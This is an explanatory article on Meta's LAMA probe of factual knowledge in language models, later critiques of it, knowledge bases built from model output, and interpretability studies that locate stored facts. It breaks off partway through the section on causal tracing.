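# LAMA and KILT: research from Meta's London AI lab on what language models know

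## What the LAMA test asked of language models, and what it found

LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis, tests how many facts a language model can supply from memory. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might fill a place in a text. Training adjusts its weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until it gives high probabilities to the words that actually occur in a large body of writing. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA to find out how well such a program could serve as a database of facts with no further training. The test presents a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and records how high the model ranks the right word. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, lists LAMA among the earliest and most widely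 used tests of its kind and collects objections to it.

### The researchers and their question

The seven authors gave their affiliations as Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now Meta FAIR) and University College London (UCL), and named no city for the Facebook side. Other records put several of them in FAIR's London office. Fabio Petroni, the first author, now leads a research group at the European laboratory EMBL, and his staff profile there, *Fabio Petroni*, lists him at FAIR in London from 2018 to 2022. dblp's *Patrick S. H. Lewis* lists both UCL and FAIR London for Lewis, and London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel* mentions an earlier post at the same office. Four of the authors listed both affiliations on the paper. Facebook (2018) described such double posts as common at FAIR, in an announcement that also welcomed the team behind Bloomsbury AI to the London office to work on text understanding.

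Sebastian Riedel, the LAMA paper's last author, led the London office and was also a professor at UCL. In The Register's interview *I radically update my course module almost every year to keep up* (2019), two months before the paper came out at a conference in Hong Kong, he framed the research as a choice between having machines "walk around with a million books and read up where needed" and having them "remember everything".

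Parametric knowledge is what a model can supply from its trained weights alone. Retrieval means searching a body of text for passages that the model reads before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) explains why the choice between them matters. Models store facts in their weights, but their access to those facts is imprecise, and in 2020 there was no settled way to update the facts or show where an answer came from. LAMA measures parametric knowledge. KILT, which many of the same people built next, requires evidence along with the answer.

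### Knowledge bases, and the labor of filling them

A knowledge base is a structured store of facts that a program can query directly. According to *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020), public knowledge bases contain millions of entities (people, places, organizations, works) and up to billions of statements about them. Search engines use knowledge bases to answer a query with a list of songs or people instead of a page of links.

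A fact is usually stored as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Longer statements become several triples. In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) turn one sentence about Leonard Nimoy's part in *Star Trek* into five triples, including (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (StarTrek, genre, ScienceFiction). To look up Dante's birthplace, a program searches for every X that completes (Dante, born in, X).

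Experts wrote the early collections of facts, such as Cyc and WordNet, by hand, which gives accurate results but scales badly. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, the free knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia, but volunteers leave gaps. Nickel and colleagues report that 71 percent of the people in Freebase, another collaborative project, had no place of birth listed, although the database's rules required one.

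Researchers therefore want to extract triples from ordinary prose by machine, which takes a chain of programs. One finds the names in a passage. Another works out that "he" in the second sentence is the poet from the first. A third, the entity linker, matches each name to a database entry, which includes deciding which Florence is meant. The last, the relation extractor, identifies how two entities are related, such as whether a city is the poet's birthplace or his place of exile. Most of these programs need examples that people have labeled, and a mistake early in the chain leads to mistakes in later steps. Orr (2013), in *50,000 Lessons on How to Read*, called relation extraction one of the hardest tasks in language processing when Google released a set of labeled examples for it, each judged by at least five people.

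A language model doesn't need anyone to design a list of relations or label its training text, and users can ask it about any relation that can be put in a sentence. Petroni and colleagues wanted to know whether language models had learned the facts.

### How BERT comes to hold facts at all

Their main subject was BERT, which Google researchers had released the year before. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Text goes into the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random. In eight cases out of ten it replaces the chosen token with a special mask marker, in one case it substitutes a random token, and in one it leaves the original in place. The model then has to predict the original token from the words on both sides. It does so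 by computing a vector **h** for the position, multiplying it by a matrix **W** with one row for every token in the vocabulary, adding a constant **b** for each token, and passing the result through a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(word | rest of the sentence) = softmax(**Wh** + **b**)

Training slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives the original token a higher probability next time. The model is trained at the same time to judge whether one sentence really follows another.

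Nothing in BERT's training is aimed specifically at facts. But the training text was English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million), and grammar alone isn't always enough to predict a missing word. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", grammar suggests only that the missing word is a place, so giving most of the probability to Florence takes something more. Devlin and colleagues used only Wikipedia's running prose, without its tables and lists, so whatever BERT learned about Dante came from sentences.

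### The test, step by step

Under LAMA's definition, a model knows a fact (subject, relation, object) if it can predict the object when that word is masked in a sentence expressing the fact. Such a sentence is called a cloze statement, after an exercise that dates from 1953. The definition concerns only the model's output, not how the model arrives at it.

The facts come from four places:

- **Google-RE** grew out of the labeled examples that Orr announced. LAMA uses 5,527 facts covering place of birth, date of birth and place of death, each with a short piece of Wikipedia text that supports it.
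- **T-REx** supplies 34,039 facts in 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018), in *T-REx*, had matched 11 million Wikidata triples to sentences in Wikipedia abstracts by machine.
- **ConceptNet** is a knowledge base of common sense. It supplies 11,458 facts in 16 relations, of the type "ravens can fly".
- **SQuAD** is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The authors picked 305 that make sense without the paragraph.

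The researchers then turned each fact into a cloze statement. For Google-RE and T-REx, they wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and used it for every triple of that relation. ConceptNet's triples were already based on everyday sentences, so they masked the object in one of those sentences. They reworded the SQuAD questions individually, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___."

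Every answer has to be a single token, which rules out answers like "New York" and excludes two of Google-RE's five relations. The researchers set this limit because a model can assemble a longer answer in several ways, each with its own settings to tune, and the tuning would obscure what they wanted to measure. The right word is also harder to pick from a longer list, and ELMo, an older model in the comparison, has a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens. The researchers therefore had every model choose from the same list, the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

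The score is precision at k (P@k), which for one fact is 1 if the right word is among the model's top k and 0 otherwise. P@1 therefore counts only the top word. When a relation allows several right answers, the test removes the other known ones from the ranking so that they don't push the tested one down. The overall score is averaged within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

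For example, Wikidata records that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, and the template turns this into "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___." BERT-large, the larger version of BERT, ranks Rome first, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. To one decimal place, Rome and Florence have the same log probability, −1.8, which is about 17 percent each if the logarithm is the natural one. The fact still counts as a failure under P@1, though it counts as a success under P@10. All five words are Italian cities, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large generally produces the right type of thing even when its answer is wrong.

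Other examples in the paper show that the scoring is pedantically strict. Gordon Scholes was a member of the Labor party, but BERT-large ranks "Labour" first and "Labor" fifth, so its answer is marked wrong. For the English bulldog, it ranks "dogs" above "dog". The strictness is a bigger problem for common-sense questions, because so many answers are reasonable. The expected ending of "Birds have ___" is "feathers", but the model's first choice is "wings".

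### What BERT competed against

A score of 30 percent means little without a comparison, so the authors also tested baselines. The simplest gives the same answers to every question about a relation, starting with the most common. It counts how often each answer appears in the test itself, information a fair method wouldn't have, so its score is the highest that fixed answers can get.

The second rival is a small knowledge base built from text with a relation extractor that Sorokin and Gurevych had published in 2017. The researchers ran the extractor on the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, collected the triples it produced, and queried those. In one version, the entity linker simply matches strings of letters. In the other, an oracle with access to the right answers does the linking, and the system gets credit for any triple with the correct relation, whatever its subject and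 object. For example, if the sentence on Conti mentions both Florence and Vienna, and the extractor wrongly outputs (Conti, born in, Vienna), the oracle links the wrong object to the right one and the system gets credit for Florence.

On the SQuAD questions, LAMA compared the language models with DrQA, a retrieval-based system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*. Its search component compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and returns five articles. A neural network trained on SQuAD's training questions then picks the stretch of text in their paragraphs that is most likely to be the answer. The LAMA researchers limited DrQA to one-token answers, as they did the other systems.

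### The scores

The table gives P@1 in percent. A dash means that the comparison does not apply.

| Facts | Number | Commonest answer | Extractor, string matching | Extractor, oracle | DrQA | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | – | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | – | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | – | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | – | 34.2 |
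| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | – | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | – | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

On Google-RE, BERT-large beats the extractor even when the extractor has the oracle's help, scoring 10.5 percent to the extractor's 7.6. But the model still ranks a wrong word first for about nine facts in ten. Its lead comes from places of birth and death. On dates of birth it scores 1.4 percent, less than the 1.9 percent it would get by always guessing the same answer.

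On T-REx, the larger and more varied set, BERT-large scores 32.3 and the extractor with the oracle scores 33.8. The comparison depends heavily on the oracle, because the extractor scores only 6.1 with string matching alone. With a competent entity linker of the time, it would presumably have scored somewhere between those two figures, and BERT-large, which had no help, is close to the top of that range. However, this compares BERT-large with only one extractor's output. The T-REx facts are Wikidata triples, so Wikidata itself would answer them all.

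The fixed guess is the more worrying comparison. It scores 22.0 on T-REx, about ten points below BERT-large, and the gap varies widely by type of relation. In one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, each subject has its own object, so the fixed guess scores only 1.8 percent, while BERT-large scores 74.5. This is the paper's best evidence that the model has stored particular facts, though it rests on two relations and 937 facts. In many-to-many relations, such as which countries have diplomatic ties, BERT-large scores 24.3 and the fixed guess 22.0. The two may be right about different facts, but for these 16 of the 41 relations, the average gives little sign that BERT-large does better than someone who has memorized the popular answers.

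On SQuAD, DrQA scores 37.5 at P@1 and BERT-large scores 17.4, a difference of about sixty of the 305 questions. At P@10 the gap shrinks to 63.5 against 57.1. Petroni and colleagues called this remarkably small, given that BERT-large had no search engine and no training on questions. That is fair, but ten tries is a generous allowance for a model that usually gets the type of answer right, and a person asking a question wants one answer. T-REx shows the same pattern, with the right word in BERT-large's top ten about 60 percent of the time and in its top hundred about 80 percent.

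No other language model came near BERT. Transformer-XL scored 18.3 on T-REx and the better version of ELMo 7.1, although that version had been trained on more text than BERT, including Wikipedia. The smaller BERT, with a third of the parameters, scored 31.1, almost as much as the large one. "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" warned against concluding that BERT's design stores facts better, because it compared existing models that differed in training text as well as design.

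### What the authors claimed, and what they held back

They claimed that BERT-large recalls facts about as well as a knowledge base extracted from text with generous help, and that building a better one from text is hard. They suspected that BERT's advantage came from being trained on more text, so they gave the extractor another 103 million words of Wikipedia, but its scores hardly changed. They therefore suggested that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted in the traditional way. They tested models from 2017 to 2019, the largest with 340 million parameters, so the scores are not direct evidence of what later models can recall.

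The researchers cautioned that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Some templates are poor, and for certain relations the researchers found wordings that worked better, so a model may know a fact but fail to produce it when given the chosen sentence. They defended using a single template by comparing the model to a knowledge base. If a knowledge base files a relation under "works-for", a user who types "is-working-for" gets nothing, and nobody makes allowances for that. They also tried ten different Wikipedia sentences for each of a sample of facts, and BERT's ranking of the right word varied less than that of most other models. However, BERT had probably seen many of those sentences in training, so memory of the wording may partly explain its consistency.

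The other caveat is that BERT-large may have answered correctly without learning the facts themselves. Its training text very likely included the sentences behind the Google-RE facts, but it could have learned only which names tend to appear near which places. One of the paper's measurements is consistent with this. BERT-large did better on T-REx when the object was common in its training text, but the frequency of the subject made no such difference. If the model had learned facts about particular subjects, it should have done better on the subjects that appeared more often.

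A clumsy template makes the LAMA score too low, and a lucky association makes it too high. The score is therefore a lower bound on knowledge only if lucky associations count as knowledge, which they do under LAMA's definition.

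## Whether a correct answer shows that the model knows the fact

Petroni and colleagues argued from LAMA's scores to a forecast about knowledge bases. The argument has two premises:

1. A model that ranks the right word first in a cloze statement knows the fact.
2. BERT-large ranks the right word first about as often as a knowledge base extracted from text gives the right answer.

From these they concluded, cautiously, that models trained on ever more text might replace such knowledge bases.

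The premise about knowing is partly a definition, and experiments can't refute that part. But the definition isn't enough to support the forecast. People use a reference work to look up things they don't already know, so its answers have to depend on the particular subject. Someone who answers "French" for every actor with a French name will often be right but would be useless as a reference work.

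The scores do support the comparison with extraction, but that comparison is evidence for the forecast only if both scores measure the same thing. They may not, because some of BERT-large's right answers may have been guesses. Most of the later research tried to find out how many were.

### Guessing from the name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagined quizzing someone who claims to know a lot of facts. The person correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked next about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the person wrongly says Italian. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, gives the same two answers. It also predicts that the native language of the French-speaking actor Orane Demazis is Albanian.

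To measure the effect on LAMA, the researchers deleted questions in two steps. They first removed every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This took out 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. Then, for each part of a person's name, they gave BERT a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the answer to the original question was among BERT's top three words for any part, they dropped the question. This took out more than half the questions on native language and nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

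On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.6 percent to 24.6 after the first filter and to 23.0 after both, a loss of about a quarter. Most of the loss came from crude cases like Fiat. Subtler guesses like the one about Jean Marais accounted for only 1.6 points, partly because the second filter applies to just seven relations.

The questions left after filtering are not much harder in themselves, so difficulty alone does not explain BERT-large's lower score. Poerner and colleagues had built a variant of BERT that receives a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links in place of the subject's name, so it cannot use the name's spelling. Its score fell only from 28.5 to 27.8 on the filtered questions. However, the filters also discard facts that BERT-large may really have learned, since a model can both know that Apple makes the Apple Watch and be able to guess it. BERT-large's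 23.0 percent is a score on questions whose answers are harder to guess from the name, and the true share of facts it knows could be higher.

### Guessing from the template

A guess can also be independent of the subject, like the fixed guess that scores 22 percent on T-REx. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test, WIKI-UNI, from the same 41 relations. Within each relation, every answer has the same number of facts. For example, a few big cities account for many of the birthplaces in LAMA, but WIKI-UNI has the same number of births for each city. The most common answer in WIKI-UNI covers only 1.7 percent of the facts.

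BERT-large gave nearly the same mix of answers on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA. The five words it predicted most often for a relation made up 58 percent of its answers on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common correct answers cover less than 8 percent of WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI.

The researchers then masked the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT-large's predictions for the second gap still correlated at above 0.6 with those it made on WIKI-UNI with the subject in place. Cao and colleagues called this guided guessing, in which the template leads the model to the usual answers and the subject moderately influences which one it chooses.

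They concluded that models like BERT can't serve as reliable knowledge bases when people query them this way. A score of 16.5 percent supports that, but it is much weaker evidence that BERT-large has learned no facts about particular subjects. The model beats the fixed guess by about 8 points on LAMA and by nearly 15 on WIKI-UNI. Some of those 15 points may come from names, because spreading the answers evenly doesn't stop the model from guessing from a name like Jean Marais. But an even spread also brings in more rare answers, and BERT-large was already worse at answers that seldom occurred in its training text, so part of the drop in its score may reflect harder facts.

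### Whether better templates find more knowledge

Petroni and colleagues had said that LAMA gives a lower bound, because a badly worded template can hide a fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the bound. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting them into a template. They made others by translating a template into German and back. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of facts, and either kept the best template for each relation or combined several. In the combination, each template *t*ᵢ gets a learned weight *w*ᵢ, and a possible answer *y* gets the score

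s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ log p(y | subject, tᵢ)

This raised BERT-base from 31.1 to 39.6 percent and BERT-large from 32.3 to 43.9 percent. On the religion relation, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than the original "x is affiliated with the y religion". If a fact counts whenever any template produces the correct answer, BERT-large reaches 56.1 percent.

Cao and colleagues replied that the better templates mostly fit the test better. They gave these examples, with P@1 on LAMA in percent:

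| Relation | Hand-written template | P@1 | Mined template | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0 | x returned to y | 43.6 |
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.0 | x was born in y | 40.3 |
| Instance of | x is a y | 30.2 | x is a small y | 52.6 |

When a model is tested on where someone worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scores nearly four times as high as the proper wording. Cao and colleagues explained this by comparing the distribution of words BERT-large predicts when the subject is masked with the distribution of right answers in the test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which would be zero if they were identical, was 19.1 with the proper wording and 2.2 with "was born in". The birthplace wording leads the model to predict the kind of cities that happen to be the answers.

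Jiang and colleagues had already published figures that partly test this objection. Besides the usual score, they reported one that gives equal weight to every distinct answer to a relation, which cuts the score for a fixed guess from 22.0 percent to 2.2. By this measure, the improved templates raise BERT-large from 25.7 to 30.7, a gain of 5 points, compared with nearly 12 on the usual score. Better wording therefore seems to bring out some additional facts, but less than half of the apparent gain remains when popular answers no longer count for more. The 56.1 percent is harder to interpret, since a model with dozens of attempts at every question will get some right by luck.

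### Negation, distraction and paraphrase

Other researchers kept LAMA's facts but changed its sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's statements. BERT-large's first choice for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" is "fly". Negation left its top word unchanged for 45 percent of the facts in many-to-one relations. Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answers "talk". When the model had already ranked the misleading word fairly high, 60 percent of its correct many-to-one answers became wrong.

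The negation result is less damaging than it looks. "X was not born in ___" has no single right ending, and people rarely write such sentences, so a model that learns by predicting text has little to learn from. The distraction result is more serious for anyone who wants to use a model as a reference work, because a database doesn't change its entry for Munich when the user mentions Prussia. BERT-large held up better on one-to-one relations such as capitals, where adding "not" left 23 percent of the top answers unchanged and misleading words spoiled 30 percent. It also beats the fixed guess most clearly on those relations. Kassner and Schütze noted too that LAMA doesn't let a model decline to answer.

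Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer stays the same when only the wording changes. Their test, ParaRel, contains 328 paraphrases for 38 of these relations. It measures consistency on relations with one right answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the model can choose only among the answers found in the data for that relation, which makes the task easier. Consistency was still poor in every model that Elazar and colleagues tested, though it varied widely between relations.

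This weakens Petroni and colleagues' defense of using a single template. A knowledge base returns nothing when the user gets a relation's name wrong, but a language model returns a different answer, and the user can't tell which wording was right.

In *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) found 44 datasets that researchers had used to probe models for facts, including LAMA-UHN, WIKI-UNI and ParaRel.

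### Encoding and recall

LAMA's definition of knowing does not distinguish between encoding (the fact is stored in the model's weights) and recall (the model can produce it when asked). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They judged both from the models' answers alone, so they could test commercial models whose weights are secret.

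Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, wrote the questions and selected the facts, choosing ones whose answers should be hard to guess and shouldn't change over time. The researchers then checked the set by hand.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same text with a direct question in place of the last sentence. Four questions test recall without that text. They ask where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk, each in two wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions. Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without "thinking", which here means writing intermediate text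 before the answer.

If a grader marks *c* of the eight answers correct and *i* incorrect, the grade for question *q* is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, which it always answers without thinking. They say it knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. LAMA's definition requires only one suitable sentence, so it is closer to their definition of encoding than to their definition of knowledge.

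The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25 to 33 percent. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that are encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20 percent of those that aren't encoded. Since these questions need no chain of deductions, the difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

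The gap between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5 percent of these facts and 99.5 percent of facts from popular pages, but it directly recalls 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it encodes and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. GPT-5 also recalls fewer encoded facts when the question reverses the order of the Wikipedia text (74 percent) than when it follows that order (82.9 percent). Reversed questions were generally no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models can recognize answers that they fail to produce.

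The design answers several of the objections to LAMA. Whether a fact counts as known no longer depends on the wording of a single template, and answers may have any length. A fixed guess is of little use when the facts are hard to guess, and it would have to be correct in both directions.

Encoding is the weaker of the two measures because a long passage may contain clues to its own ending, which is the same problem as in the Jean Marais example. Calderon and colleagues relied on a language model's judgment that the answers weren't guessable. The smallest model they tested, Gemma3-1B, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to guess most of the answers from the passages. A stronger model could still infer more from the same clues.

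Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge also comes from their definitions. Encoding requires at least one success out of two, while knowledge requires four out of four. A model that passed each recall question 93 percent of the time, independently, would fail at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts. Real failures are less evenly spread, as the results for obscure facts and reversed questions show, but a model that fails to recall a quarter of the facts can still get fewer than a quarter of its answers wrong.

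Unlike ParaRel, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. But they compared the overall distribution of grades under two wordings, where opposite changes on individual facts could cancel out. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that wording still matters in multiple-choice tests. Rewording only the wrong options lowered the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by about 12 to 13 percent on one science test, and small gaps remained in frontier models. WikiProfile doesn't test negation or misleading words. It also leaves refusals out of the grade, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell the facts it knows from those it doesn't.

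### The forecast about knowledge bases

A model could know many facts and still make a poor knowledge base. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argued that language models could not broadly replace knowledge bases, and illustrated the reasons with GPT-3's answers about Alan Turing. The model completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with Warrington, but he died in Wilmslow. Nothing in the answer shows where the mistake came from, and a curator has no entry to correct. Turing never married, which Wikidata records explicitly, but GPT-3's answer gave him a wife. It is also impossible to list everything the model holds. Razniewski and colleagues suggested using models to help maintain knowledge bases, for example by giving a second opinion on a proposed new fact.

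Razniewski later helped to build knowledge bases from models. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method, which starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program asks a model for triples about him, picks out the new entities among the objects, asks for triples about those, and so on. One run with GPT-4.1 cost over $14,000 and produced GPTKB v1.5, with 100 million triples. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 75 percent of them were true, a higher share than in earlier knowledge bases extracted from text but lower than in those that people curate.

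The audit also found that only 16 percent of the spouse triples had a matching triple in the reverse direction, from the other partner. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing triples, it named the right person 9 times, gave a wrong answer 78 times and gave no answer 13 times.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses another weakness, which is that a model works with names and has no identifiers for the things they stand for. Its program attaches a short description to each entity, so that Munich the city and *Munich* the film get separate entries. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, contains 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1. People checked a sample of 200 triples against the web and found 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8 percent weren't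 in Wikidata, and most of those turned out to be real. The rise in accuracy from 75 percent is not a reliable measure of progress, because the model, the method and the checking all changed. GPTKB 2.0 also makes mistakes on queries that need a complete list. For example, it lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21.

The AKBC Shared Task, a 2026 contest, is for models with at most 32 billion parameters and no access to outside sources. Unlike LAMA, it requires a system to return every correct object for a subject and relation, or an empty list if there is none. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry that used a model with 24 billion parameters and scored 0.62 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers. The entry scored 0.95 on countries that share a land border and 0.23 on the capacity of stadiums and other venues. On the validation data,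 removing the step-by-step reasoning cut the overall score from 0.65 to 0.43, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding about thinking. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), written for the same contest, reports that models trained to follow instructions sometimes retrieve markedly fewer facts than the base models they came from.

Petroni and colleagues' forecast was about knowledge bases extracted from text in the traditional way, and it has held up well against those. GPTKB v1.5 is more accurate than such systems were and several times larger than two well-known examples, NELL and ReVerb, although those date from 2010 and 2011. It would be harder for GPTKB to replace Wikidata, which has 1.6 billion statements that its editors can correct at any time. GPTKB 2.0 stays as it is until someone runs the program again or builds a way to update it. It also gives no source for any of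 its triples, so a reader who doubts one has to look for evidence elsewhere.

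## Where in the network a fact is stored

An editor can correct a fact in a knowledge base by changing one record. LAMA and the tests that followed it measured only a model's answers, which can't show whether the network contains a similar record for each fact. Finding out requires interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

### How LAMA's facts reached interpretability

Interpretability researchers adopted LAMA's format for testing facts, in which the model receives the subject and relation and predicts the object. This format suits experiments inside a network. The right answer is usually a single token, so researchers can compare its probability before and after they intervene in the network. They also know where the subject appears in the sentence and can change the subject without changing the relation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for such experiments,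 notes that researchers still typically frame facts as subject-relation-object triples.

Much of the data came from LAMA too. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel from LAMA's 41 templates, dropping three poorly defined relations and adding paraphrases, some of them from the templates that Jiang and colleagues had mined. They took the facts from T-REx, as LAMA had. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) then used ParaRel to look for individual facts inside BERT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) turned ParaRel's entries into CounterFact, 21,919 records for testing edits to a model. CounterFact has since been used in experiments on many other models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used it to study Mamba, which isn't a transformer (the design behind BERT and GPT).

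*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) reused only part of LAMA, keeping the 41 relations and their templates but drawing new facts from Wikidata. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions research on language models as knowledge bases only as background. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, also studied how models recall facts about a named subject, but they took their questions from PopQA, a separate set built from Wikidata. Interpretability researchers would probably have adopted triples without LAMA, since triples are much older, but LAMA gave them a ready set of facts in wording that models could complete.

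### Layers, feed-forward blocks and activations

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. For token *i*, the vector **h** after layer *l* is

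**h**(i, l) = **h**(i, l − 1) + **a**(i, l) + **m**(i, l)

where **a** comes from the attention block and **m** from the feed-forward block. The numbers that the network computes for a particular sentence are its activations. They change with every sentence, while the weights stay the same.

Inside the feed-forward block, one matrix of weights turns the token's vector into a longer list of activations, and a second matrix turns that list back into a vector of the original length. Each position in the longer list is a neuron, and BERT-base has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. Mor Geva and colleagues had suggested that these blocks work as a memory, in which a neuron responds to a certain pattern in the text and adds its own vector to the output. Dai and Meng both built on this idea.

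### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues adopted LAMA's definition of knowing a fact and tried to find the neurons behind a correct answer. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave BERT-base a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the gap. They raised the neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value *w̄*, and added up how strongly the probability *P* of "Dublin" responded:

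Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Neurons scoring more than a fifth of the highest score became candidates. Some of these might respond to grammar or to a particular word, so the researchers repeated the procedure with paraphrases and kept only the neurons that were candidates for most of the paraphrases.

The method left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

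Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active changed the probability by less than 2 percent. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but about 70 percent of the probability remained without them, so they can't be the only place the fact is stored. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons probably have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin.

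*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, although it used only 20 prompts and a different type of model. Eight neurons appeared in the results for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers were as different as Paris and Jupiter. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. A neuron can evidently influence an answer without containing any of it. It is not yet known whether this applies to the neurons Dai and colleagues identified in BERT.

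### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers that predicts each token from the ones before it. Their first method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the prediction.
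3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third shows how much that vector contributes to the answer. On average across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

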